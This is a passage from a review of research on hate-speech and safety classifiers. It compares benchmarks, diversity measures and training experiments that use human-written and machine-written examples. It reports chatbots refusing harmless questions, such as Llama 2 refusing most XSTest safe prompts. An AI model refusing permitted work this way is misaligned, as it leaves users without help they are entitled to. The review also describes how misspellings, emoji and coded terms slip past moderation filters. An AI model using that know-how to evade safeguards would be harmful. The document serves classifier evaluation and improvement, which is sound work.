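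Replies that quote hate had not become easier to classify. Averaged over several definitions, Llama 3 mislabelled 94% of them, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama 3 also mislabelled 71% of reclaimed slurs. Many of the texts that every language model in the GAHD project got wrong were of the same kind. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but quotation seems to be a more persistent problem than spelling.

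More recent systems still do worse on hate speech as a whole than on other kinds of harm. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.0% on hate speech, even in its strict setting, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 42.2%. Hate speech was the weakest category for all three, while Qwen3Guard scored 100% and GPT-5.2 99% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scores aren't broken down by phrasing, so they don't show which forms of hate speech the systems missed.

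The evidence on reclaimed slurs is more specific. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post. The models' agreement with the majority of these judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 again means chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every model scored below zero for the n-word. WildGuard, a classifier for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

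Giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some of them but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, improved from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language. But the line also lowered its scores for derogatory posts, which raises the risk of missing real abuse.

All eight models date from 2024. The comparison is also hard because the judges had to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system usually can't know that, and a hand-written training example can convey it only if the text contains a clue, such as the choir in the table above.

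### Implied insults, sarcasm and coded terms

Hateful text without rude words causes misses instead of false alarms. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent such text to five commercial moderation services in 2024. One of their sources was ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly hateful and harmless statements written by the language model GPT-3. Perspective missed 75% of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but only 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of mostly explicit comments that people posted online. Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and 8% of those in Civil Comments.

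The services also missed implied hate written by people. In a collection of real posts that rely on stereotypes, Perspective missed 55% and Amazon 25%. Implied insults therefore seem hard to detect whoever writes them. An early language model could produce plenty that got past commercial classifiers, which is evidence that human writers aren't the only source of subtle text.

Part of the problem was the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless statement from ToxiGen, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the missed statements, so a developer should try lowering it before paying anyone to write new examples.

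Hand-built tests are much less useful for sarcasm and coded terms. HateCheck leaves out humour, and Hartmann and colleagues group sarcasm, stereotypes and metaphor together as implicit hate, without scoring each separately. Coded terms are even harder to test, because the test writers must know the code, and a fixed set can't contain terms that people invent after its release. Zhang and colleagues found that most research on language models and harmful text deals with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label. So there are few scores for sarcasm and coded terms, where an insider's knowledge would seem most useful.

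### Emoji in place of words

For *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) searched Twitter for hateful uses of emoji and sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets by how the emoji worked. They built seven functional tests from what they found. In one test, an emoji replaces the name of a group. In another, it turns a neutral sentence hostile, as in "My new manager is from Millbrook 🤮". The full set has 3,930 texts, including contrast texts in which the researchers changed the target, reversed the sentiment or removed the emoji.

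Perspective detected 98% of hateful sentences that named the group in words, but 14% of the same sentences when an emoji replaced the group's name. When emoji replaced both the group and the hostile word, or the group and a threatening verb, it detected none. A classifier trained on the data from *Learning from the Worst* did only slightly better, with 33% and 3%. The writers on that project had hardly used emoji, which shows that people can also overlook a whole form of hateful writing.

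Kirk's team then had ten writers spend three weeks producing emoji examples against a live classifier, with a contrasting example for each. Training on the 5,912 results raised accuracy from 33% to 83% on sentences where an emoji replaced the word for the group, and from 3% to between 70% and 79% on sentences with two replacements. Nearly all the benefit came from the first week. On a separate set of the writers' emoji texts, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after about 2,000 examples and then levelled off. Performance on text without emoji hardly changed.

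When the researchers removed the hostile emoji from sentences like the one about the manager, leaving a neutral statement about a protected group, the classifier trained on the first week's examples still got only 45% right. The same team designed both the tests and the training project, although with different annotators, so the improvement may partly reflect a shared idea of what hateful emoji look like.

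A few thousand hand-written texts can fix a narrow weakness in a classifier once someone has found it, which in this case required searching real tweets.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Translating a test only partly works for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has up to 27 tests for each of ten languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 texts, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

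*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapted HateCheck for Singapore, covering Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. For Singlish, ChatGPT translated the templates and bilingual translators checked them. Of the 601 templates in the final set, 371 came from ChatGPT, 77 came unchanged from HateCheck, and the translators had to write the other 153, about a quarter, themselves.

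The team trained five small language models on English hate speech datasets. Most of them reached around 84% accuracy on ordinary English test posts. On the Singlish tests, the five models correctly labelled an average of 95% of harmless texts but only 28% of hateful ones. Adding Mandarin and Malay training data raised the average for hateful texts to 46%. For hateful texts in Tamil, which was in neither training set, the average rose from 1% to 6%.

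Those averages include some very weak models. With the larger training set, Mistral caught between 68% and 96% of the Singlish texts in the tests of explicit insults and threats, while another model, SEA-LION, caught almost none. But in every language, Mistral still misclassified at least 78% of the replies that quote hate, so using a stronger model did not fix that weakness.

Dialect can also cause false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues cite research finding that classifiers associate features of African American English with hate speech, so the classifiers may flag harmless text because of its dialect.

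Commercial filters had similar gaps. *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduces RabakBench, a set of Singaporean safety tests. On its Singlish texts, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had an F1 of 71% for hateful text, 30% for insults and 27% for self-harm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out that RabakBench's prompts come from online forums and mainly reflect conversations between people. Native speakers wrote or checked all of SEA-SafeguardBench's own tests, which contain messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies in seven Southeast Asian languages.

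Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) extended the Singaporean tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*. Language models again drafted the translations, and two native speakers per language edited or replaced them. Three more native speakers then checked each of 16,415 texts, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed and which none found unnatural. About 5% of the texts were nonsensical, because of translation errors or because the idea made no sense locally. Slang was still difficult for the models that the team evaluated. Tests based on it were the hardest, and the models also struggled with implied hate and replies to hate.

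### Harmless requests that look unsafe

Like classifiers, chatbots can misjudge a harmless question because of one alarming word, and refuse to answer it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a figure of speech or a word with two meanings, and others mention violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. One type is about discrimination against imaginary victims, as in "Why should white grapes not have kids?" The researchers wrote the questions by hand but used dictionaries and GPT-4 to find ideas.

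They also made small edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe set is necessary because a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions. In 2023, Mistral's model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it answered even the most unsafe ones.

With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2, then Meta's newest model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting, such as a game or a sport. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14% of the safe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 6%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. These figures are old, but the large drop after removing the instructions shows that fixing such errors doesn't always require new training examples.

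Developers now also use XSTest to measure how often safety classifiers flag safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, reports fewer such false alarms than an earlier classifier that wrote out its reasoning. XSTest's unsafe prompts are just as important here, because a model that never flagged anything would make no errors on the safe ones. *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety model for Indian languages, made no errors on the safe prompts, which its developers describe as exceptional, but it flagged only 59% of the unsafe ones.

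### When a language model writes the tests

As with model-in-the-loop writing, a classifier's failures are only indirect evidence of what language models leave out when they write. The two BERT classifiers in HateCheck were trained on tweets, so their failures suggest gaps in found text. To test a language model directly, researchers have to ask it for a particular form and examine the output.

For *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to write texts in 24 of HateCheck's 29 forms, leaving out only the misspellings. Their prompts began with HateCheck's description of the form. Where that was not enough, they reworded the description, added a HateCheck example or supplied a list of slurs.

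A second model then checked whether each text had the required form. For negated hate, it judged whether the text contained a negation. A program then removed the negating words, and the model judged whether the remaining text was hateful. A text passed only if both answers were yes. These checks removed about a fifth of the 5,874 texts.

GPT-3.5 failed most often when asked to write five forms: harmless words that resemble slurs, negated hate, neutral statements about a group, and two forms in which the hate had to appear in a later clause or sentence. When asked for negated hate, for instance, it sometimes wrote praise with no negation. It succeeded more often with the other 19 forms, which include explicit insults, threats and implied insults.

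Some generated texts passed the automatic check but did not test what they were meant to test. When asked for a reclaimed slur, GPT-3.5 wrote "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. When asked for a harmless word that resembles a slur, it wrote a message wishing someone a "transparent and fulfilling day". Both texts reached the final dataset. They are accurately labelled as harmless, but a classifier that flags every slur would already classify them correctly, so it would learn nothing from them.

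Human reviewers examined 951 of the texts. Among those that had passed the automatic check, about one in 14 had the wrong label, and an expert found that about one in nine did not have the intended form. Crowdworkers agreed so little about form that their judgments are of limited use. In one error, GPT-3.5 called for violence against heterosexual people as an example of abuse against a group outside the definition of hate, but HateCheck's definition includes attacks based on sexual orientation.

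Jin's team also ran HateBERT, an older hate speech classifier, on both sets. The machine-written texts were harder for it in 10 of the 13 hateful forms, and the hand-written ones were harder in 7 of the 11 harmless forms (the others were close or went the other way). GPT-3.5 tended to express hate without slurs or swearing, and its wording was more varied than HateCheck's templates. Its harmless texts often lacked the feature that makes a hard negative difficult to classify.

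The comparison understates what human writers can do, since HateCheck deliberately uses blunt sentences and repeats them for seven groups. But it does show a specific use for human writers, which is to write the forms for which most generated texts are unusable. Jin and colleagues suggest returning to human writing for these forms, and mention reclaimed slurs and harmless lookalikes as the two main difficulties.

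GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failure to include a negation is unlikely to be typical of models in 2026. Language models already do some of the writing. For *SEAHateCheck*, a model wrote 19,802 additional texts in a more casual style, using the human-checked ones as examples. Native speakers checked a sample of 400. Ng and colleagues chose that model partly because it refused fewer requests.

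In both projects, though, people had already decided which forms to request, and most of those forms came from the interviews and reading done for HateCheck. Neither project tested whether a language model, given only a definition of hate speech, would have produced cases such as a victim quoting an insult or a choir using a reclaimed name.

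## How machine-written harmful text differs from human text

A language model can write thousands of harmful examples in a few hours, but they may resemble each other much more than the same number of texts by different people. How similar they are depends partly on the model and partly on the rest of the process, such as the examples it is given to imitate and the software that filters and labels its output.

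### The steps of a generation pipeline

ToxiGen, the set of subtle statements that commercial moderation services handled badly, is a well-documented example. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) took hostile seed sentences from hate forums and Reddit, and neutral ones from blogs and news articles. They showed some of these to GPT-3, added its best responses to the seeds, and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 sentences for each of 13 groups.

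Each prompt then consisted of several seed sentences about one group, and GPT-3 added another like them. The new sentence took its label from the prompt, so any sentence generated from hostile seeds was labelled toxic. This produced 274,186 statements, 98.2% of them free of slurs and swearing. People read a sample of 792 and judged that 90% could have passed as human writing. For about 14,000 statements, a classifier also scored the sentence while GPT-3 was writing it, and the scores steered the wording towards text the classifier would mislabel, much as live feedback does for human writers.

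Newer pipelines usually add a filter that removes refusals, near-duplicates and nonsense, and they often have other models label each text.

### Measuring variety

Suppose two writers each produce three insults about people from Millbrook.

- Set A: "Millbrook people are very slow." "Millbrook people are very rude." "Millbrook people are very loud."
- Set B: "Millbrook people are very slow." "Nobody from there can count." "Their brightest bulb is broken."

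The simplest measure of vocabulary variety divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Researchers also count the different terms of one kind, such as insults. Pletenev and colleagues found 390 different insults in human-annotated data and much more repetition in model-written data.

N-gram diversity applies the same idea to runs of *n* words. Set A has 12 two-word runs, such as "people are", but only 6 different ones. The version in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds the ratios for runs of one to four words, so the maximum score is 4. Set A scores 2.19 and Set B scores 4, counting only runs that fall within a single sentence.

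The compression ratio is a file's compressed size divided by its original size, so a lower number means more repetition. (Some researchers divide the other way round.) Programs such as gzip save space by replacing repeated text with a short pointer to its first appearance. The three sentences in Set A have 31 characters each and start with the same 26. If a pointer takes up 3 characters, the set shrinks from 93 characters to 31 + 8 + 8 = 47. Set B has no repeated text long enough to be worth replacing.

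| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words / all words | 7/15 = 0.47 | 15/15 = 1 |
| Different two-word runs / all two-word runs | 6/12 = 0.5 | 12/12 = 1 |
| Compressed size / original size | 47/93 = 0.51 | 1 |
| Different accusations | 3 | 1 |

Set B looks more varied on the first three measures, but its only claim is that Millbrook people are stupid. A classifier trained on it would get no examples about rudeness or noise.

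Average embedding distance is meant to measure how much the texts in a set vary in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the similarity score of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the three pairs in a set have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average is 0.2. Wording also affects this measure, so it is only a rough guide to how many different ideas a set contains.

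Differences in text length can distort these comparisons. Longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers their share of different words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares news summaries by six language models with summaries by journalists, and some of its measures give conflicting results about which are more varied. After the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, the models' summaries were more repetitive than the journalists', as measured by compression ratio.

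### Where a pipeline loses variety

| Step | Possible loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | A form missing from the seeds stays rare in the output | Inferred |
| Prompt | A fixed template produces similar texts | Demonstrated for hate speech |
| Model's safety training | The model refuses, or writes something mild | Demonstrated for hate speech, but which forms suffer most is inferred |
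| Model's post-training in general | Repeated requests produce the same few ideas | Demonstrated for other text, inferred for harmful text |
| Filter | A classifier discards harmful texts that it fails to recognise | Inferred |
| Automatic labelling | Edge cases get wrong labels, or the team drops them | Wrong labels demonstrated, loss of variety inferred |

After ten neutral sentences about a group, GPT-3 often wrote another neutral one, so the examples a model is given shape its output. But models also add new material. The generated hateful tweets in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) contained many hateful terms absent from the original tweets.

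Changing the prompt can make a model's texts much more varied. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found in *PersonaHate* (2026) that asking a model to write as a different character each time raised the average embedding distance between its texts from 0.42 to 0.58.

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models for statements about 34 groups, using negative prompts half the time and neutral or positive prompts the other half. With the models' safeguards in place, about 35% of the outputs were unusable, mainly because the model refused. Only 14% of the rest were hateful, so the models softened or avoided many of the negative requests even when they answered.

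Refusals make a dataset smaller, but they make it less varied only if the model refuses some kinds of text more than others. That seems likely, since Górski and colleagues lost many of their self-harm requests to refusals. Deshpande and colleagues address this by steering a model's internal activity while it writes.

#### Post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how it affects the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. The average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt was 0.32 before post-training and 0.11 or 0.12 in the two finished assistants.

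On the story prompts, the wording became more varied, with a measure of distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished assistants behaved like the writer of Set B, who finds new words for one idea. A model acting as judge also rated their stories as better more than 97% of the time.

How much variety a model loses seems to depend on what it is trained on. Olmo 3 lost 62% of its variety in a training stage that used example answers from only two other models, and 38% with a broader mixture. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers are already strikingly similar after the first stage of post-training. But in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the stage that most narrowed the output was different for a smaller and a larger version of the previous Olmo model.

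Using several models might not help much if they all produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 language models often gave nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that evidence weaker than it looked. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other because they share a subject and format, so between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original threshold for "similar". Some convergence remained after they allowed for this. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But the 2025 study collected no answers from people, so nobody knows how often people would have done the same.

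The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model generates text can't restore the variety, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead, which reliably raised the measured variety. Together with the result from *PersonaHate*, this suggests that a team can recover some of the lost variety by asking the model for different things. It is still unclear whether this can recover the rare forms that matter most for a safety classifier.

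#### Filters and automatic judges

For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues needed harmful text to test chatbots. They had a model without safeguards write 100 questions in each of ten categories, dropped half as poor or repetitive, and collected five answers to each remaining question. Of those 2,500 answers, they kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged.

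Two people then read 400 of the kept answers and judged them all harmful. They did not read the 1,143 discarded answers, some of which may have been harmful texts that the service missed. A new classifier trained on such data could miss the same kinds of harmful text.

Automatic judges are less accurate on texts that people disagree about. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues had six models and moderation tools vote on each label, and three people checked 400 of the results. When all three people agreed, the vote matched them 98% of the time. On the other 119 texts, the published figures imply that the vote matched the majority of the three only about 61% of the time.

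A team that kept only the texts on which all the judges agree would lose many of them. In a trial on existing posts, all six judges recognised only 31% of the hateful ones, even though the researchers had already removed the middle category, "offensive". Hand-written datasets can lose edge cases in the same way if all the checkers must agree, as in *SEAHateCheck*.

### Variety in one text and across a set

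A model can use a varied vocabulary in every text and still repeat itself across thousands of them. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people, all on the same question. ChatGPT's essays had more varied vocabulary on all six measures, and the two newest versions differed most from people. But each score covers a single essay, so a version's average would have been just as high if all 30 of its essays had made the same argument in the same words.

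In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six language models answer political tweets in place of 1,186 real users, then measured vocabulary as they added more replies to the sample. The models' vocabulary was richer than people's in small samples but more repetitive in large ones. A developer who reads only twenty outputs could easily overestimate the variety in a set of twenty thousand.

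Showing the models a user's earlier tweets brought their vocabulary closer to that of real users, but it also made them exaggerate, with more partisan hashtags and emoji and more toxic language than the users they were imitating. By contrast, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites research in which models expressed less negative emotion than people do. Depending on the prompt, a model may write abuse that is too mild or so exaggerated that it reads like a caricature. Either problem could leave a dataset short of the moderately hostile remarks that are close calls for a classifier, though neither project tested this.

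Recent comparisons of other kinds of writing are less consistent. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared continuations of the same passages by people and by models. The two used about equally varied vocabulary, but the models' text compressed better, and after roughly 20 sentences it became steadily more repetitive. The gap was smaller between posts on Reddit and posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Since abusive posts are usually short, compressing them one at a time would probably reveal little. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports the opposite result, with a ratio of 0.587 for machine text and 0.541 for human text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human writing was more varied than text a model had reworded, but not on every measure.

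### HateBench

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues compared hateful text from people and six models. Three of them labelled the models' output and kept 7,838 texts after removing refusals. The human texts came from an existing collection of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube posts. The researchers plotted 1,000 texts from each source on a two-dimensional map that places similar texts close together. The human texts overlapped somewhat with the models' texts but were more scattered, and GPT-4's texts lay farthest from the human ones.

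This is weaker evidence for human variety than it first appears. The human texts came from a large number of people on three websites, while the machine texts came from six fixed prompts. A wider range of prompts might have spread the machine texts out considerably. Maps of this kind also distort large distances, so GPT-4's position on the map means little by itself. Because the human texts were found online rather than commissioned, they are limited evidence about what paid writers produce.

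The researchers also ran eight hate speech classifiers on both kinds of text. The table gives macro F1 for four of them.

| Classifier | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | GPT-4 | OPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.621 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| The classifier from *Learning from the Worst* | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.710 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
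| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.949 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.742 |

Machine text was usually easier to classify than human text, which fits the idea that it is less varied. GPT-4 was the main exception. More than half of its harmless texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82% for GPT-3.5 to 46% for GPT-4. The stronger model produced harder negatives (harmless texts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones) without being asked to, but friendly swearing is only one of many kinds of hard negative.

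Scores also differed by target group, and which group scored higher depended on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. On human posts, Perspective did better on text about gay people (0.804) than on text about straight people (0.757). On machine text, it did worse on text about gay people (0.667) than on text about straight people (0.834). A developer who tested on only one kind of text could easily try to improve performance on the wrong group.

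### Spelling changes

People misspell insults to get them past filters. Researchers have written programs to imitate this, most of which follow rules such as swapping two letters. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead collected the spellings that people actually use. Its software searched 18 million sentences for words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, and found more than 600,000 variants. People repeat letters, add hyphens, and use capitals to bring out a second insult, as in "MillCROOK".

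The team then checked how many of each program's misspellings also occur in real comments. TextBugger was the most realistic of the three rule-based programs they tested. For five common offensive words, 51.6% of its variants had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. For some 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of its variants appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. The figures for the spellings the team had collected were 82.4% and 55.7%. Those spellings had an advantage because they came from similar comments, but both crowdworkers and professional annotators also found them more convincing as human writing than TextBugger's.

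These percentages show how much of a program's output is realistic. They don't measure coverage, which is the share of people's misspellings that a program also produces. Letter-swapping rules would never produce "MillCROOK", because inventing it requires knowing that "crook" is an insult. A current language model could probably invent it.

Later researchers have used both approaches. *NoisyHate* (2023) is a test set of misspellings written by people, sorted into five types. The dataset in *ContiGuard* (2026) still uses fixed rules to insert, remove, repeat and swap letters. According to *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), classifiers trained on one kind of change usually do worse on texts that mix several, even if the mixture includes the kind they were trained on. A team that generates misspellings by rule therefore needs rules for many kinds of change.

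### Word substitutions

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports an early comparison of 43 crowdworkers and four programs on the same 170 film reviews, in which the programs did well. The task was to change individual words, without changing the meaning, until a classifier mistook a positive review for a negative one or the reverse. The workers saw the classifier's response after each attempt.

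People fooled the classifier with 48.8% of the reviews. Two of the four programs did slightly worse, at 38.2% and 43.0%, and the other two succeeded almost every time. Raters then judged that only 58% of the people's successful reviews had kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the programs. People therefore fooled the classifier while keeping the sentiment in about 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler, the best program, did so in about 92%. In most comparisons, the raters found the human and machine text about equally natural.

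People needed about 11 attempts per success, while some programs needed thousands. The rules also hindered people, who could replace words but not add, remove or rearrange any. When the same workers wrote reviews from scratch, they fooled the classifier 80% of the time. The experiment suggests that people have no special talent for choosing synonyms. It is weaker evidence about abuse, where a writer can change the whole approach, for example by turning an insult into a compliment.

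### Whether a difference matters to a classifier

A difference between texts may affect one classifier and not another, so comparing the texts alone doesn't show whether the difference matters. One of the programs that Le and colleagues tested changed only the accents on letters. This made almost no difference to a classifier that removes accents before processing the text, but it caused errors on nearly every text for a classifier that keeps them.

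More variety isn't always better. Hadad and colleagues found that random words strung together were harder to compress than anything written by people or models, but such text would be useless as training data. Mistakes such as a text in the wrong language or a harmful text with the wrong label can also add variety to a set.

Machine-written text that differs from human writing can still help classifiers detect abuse written by people. Training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three datasets of subtle, human-written abuse, one of them from *Learning from the Worst*.

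## Training experiments that compare human and machine-written examples

The most direct way to find out whether human writing improves a classifier is to train one copy on human-written examples and another on machine-written ones, then test both on text from a third source. The comparison is fair only if the two training sets have the same size, the same proportion of harmful texts and equally accurate labels. Most published experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Several also use human-written text that was collected from existing sources, so they provide little evidence about writers who work to a brief.

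### Contrast pairs by people and by programs

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) came close to a fair comparison for one narrow job, editing hateful or sexist texts to make contrast pairs. It used existing human edits, taken from *Learning from the Worst* for hate speech and from an earlier project with trained crowdworkers for sexism.

Three programs then edited the same originals. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, were prompted to flip the label. Polyjuice, based on the older GPT-2, makes general-purpose changes such as adding a negation, whether or not they affect the label.

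The team trained copies of RoBERTa on equal numbers of texts. In the hate speech experiment, half of each training set was original entries and half was edits. In the sexism experiment, only a quarter were edits, because the crowdworkers had edited sexist texts but not harmless ones. The team tested the models on datasets that other teams had collected, four for hate speech and three for sexism, and on HateCheck.

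On hate speech, the classifier trained with human edits did best on these outside tests, and the one trained with ChatGPT's edits came close. On sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Classifiers trained with edits by Flan-T5 or Polyjuice did poorly. However, on new texts from the same source as the training data, the classifier trained with human edits did worse than one trained on originals alone. A team that tests only on its own data could therefore conclude that the edits weren't worth paying for.

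Many of the automatic edits did not flip the label, although the team trained the classifiers on the assumption that all of them did. Two of the researchers read 100 edits per program for each task, without looking at the originals, and found that 57% of the automatic sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. ChatGPT failed 14% of the time on sexism and 42% on hate speech, which implies that the other two programs failed about four times in five on average. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" by replacing "more" with "less", and the new sentence went into the training data as harmless.

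Edits made up half of the hate speech training set, and 42% of ChatGPT's edits had the wrong label, so about a fifth of the training data for the classifier that used them was mislabelled. The projects that commissioned the human edits had checked them and removed the invalid ones. ChatGPT's edits still worked nearly as well as the human ones, so much of the gap may be due to the labels and not the writing. The gap was also larger for hate speech than for sexism, where ChatGPT made fewer labelling errors.

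Sen and colleagues recommend that people check automatic edits, but they did not train a classifier on checked edits. If checked edits worked as well as hand-written ones for training, a team could pay people to check edits instead of writing them, which takes less time.

Some evidence suggests that the writing matters too. ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 words in each hate speech entry, while people changed 6.7. When the original and edited texts differ in many places, a classifier has many ways to tell them apart, most of which have nothing to do with hate. The team also estimated that a classifier could learn the labels of ChatGPT's hate speech edits more easily than those of people's edits. The team suggests that people's edits prepare a classifier better for unfamiliar text because they are harder to learn.

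### Toxic sentences for a rewriting model

Pletenev and colleagues compared human and synthetic text for detoxification, a related task in which a model rewrites a toxic sentence in neutral words and keeps its meaning. The model is trained on pairs of toxic sentences and their neutral versions. The human-made pairs came from the ParaDetox dataset. For the synthetic pairs, five language models, modified so that they would not refuse, rewrote existing sentences to make them toxic. Each model did this separately for the neutral sentences in ParaDetox and for negative film reviews.

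The team trained the same rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested it on held-out ParaDetox sentences. The joint score in the table combines how often the output is non-toxic, how well it keeps the meaning and how fluent it is. The last column gives the number of different insults left in the output.

| Toxic sentences | Different insults in training data | Joint score | Different insults left in output |
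|---|---|---|---|
| Human (ParaDetox) | 390 | 0.481 | 34 |
| From ParaDetox: Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.434 | 45 |
| From ParaDetox: Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.451 | 37 |
| From ParaDetox: Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.428 | 45 |
| From ParaDetox: Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.455 | 36 |
| From ParaDetox: Cogito 8B | 310 | 0.459 | 36 |
| From film reviews: Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.322 | 42 |
| From film reviews: Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.362 | 47 |
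| From film reviews: Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.349 | 49 |
| From film reviews: Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.338 | 40 |
| From film reviews: Cogito 8B | 371 | 0.334 | 40 |

Models trained on the human data scored highest on every measure, which the researchers attribute to its wider range of insults. Their figures only weakly support that explanation. The film-review sets contained an average of 360 different insults, compared with 326 in the sets made from ParaDetox, yet models trained on the film-review sets scored much lower. Among the sets made from ParaDetox, the one with the fewest different insults produced the third-best model.

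A count of different insults also doesn't show how often each one occurs. The most common swear word in the data written by Qwen3 32B appeared 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data. That imbalance may matter more than whether a dataset has 310 or 390 different insults.

The low scores for the film-review sets probably have a simpler cause. The models were trained on film reviews and then had to rewrite a different kind of sentence, and their outputs kept much less of the original meaning. The sets made from ParaDetox allow a fairer comparison, in which the joint score was 5% to 11% lower with synthetic data than with human data. Even that comparison favours the human data, which came from the same collection as the test.

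GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the output of the model trained on human-written examples better in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and the low end of that range is close to an even split.

The result is also weak evidence for commissioning writers, because ParaDetox's toxic sentences appear to have been taken from existing text. Vocabulary also probably matters more in detoxification than in classification, because a rewriting model has to remove every insult in a sentence, while a classifier can flag the sentence if it recognizes one.

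### Adding machine-written text to found text

Adding machine-written examples to found text improved hate speech classification in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021). The researchers trained GPT-2 on each of five hate speech datasets, had it write more texts in the same style, and added these to the original data. Adding 80,000 generated texts raised the F1 of a BERT classifier by an average of 11.3%, compared with 7.0% for adding up to 80,000 posts that people had written and labelled for the other four datasets.

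The machine-written texts had an advantage because they imitated the dataset used to test the classifier, while the human posts came from projects with other sources and definitions. So the result is better evidence that relevant text helps than that machines should write it. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to a wider vocabulary and note that their classifiers still had trouble with sarcasm and implied hate.

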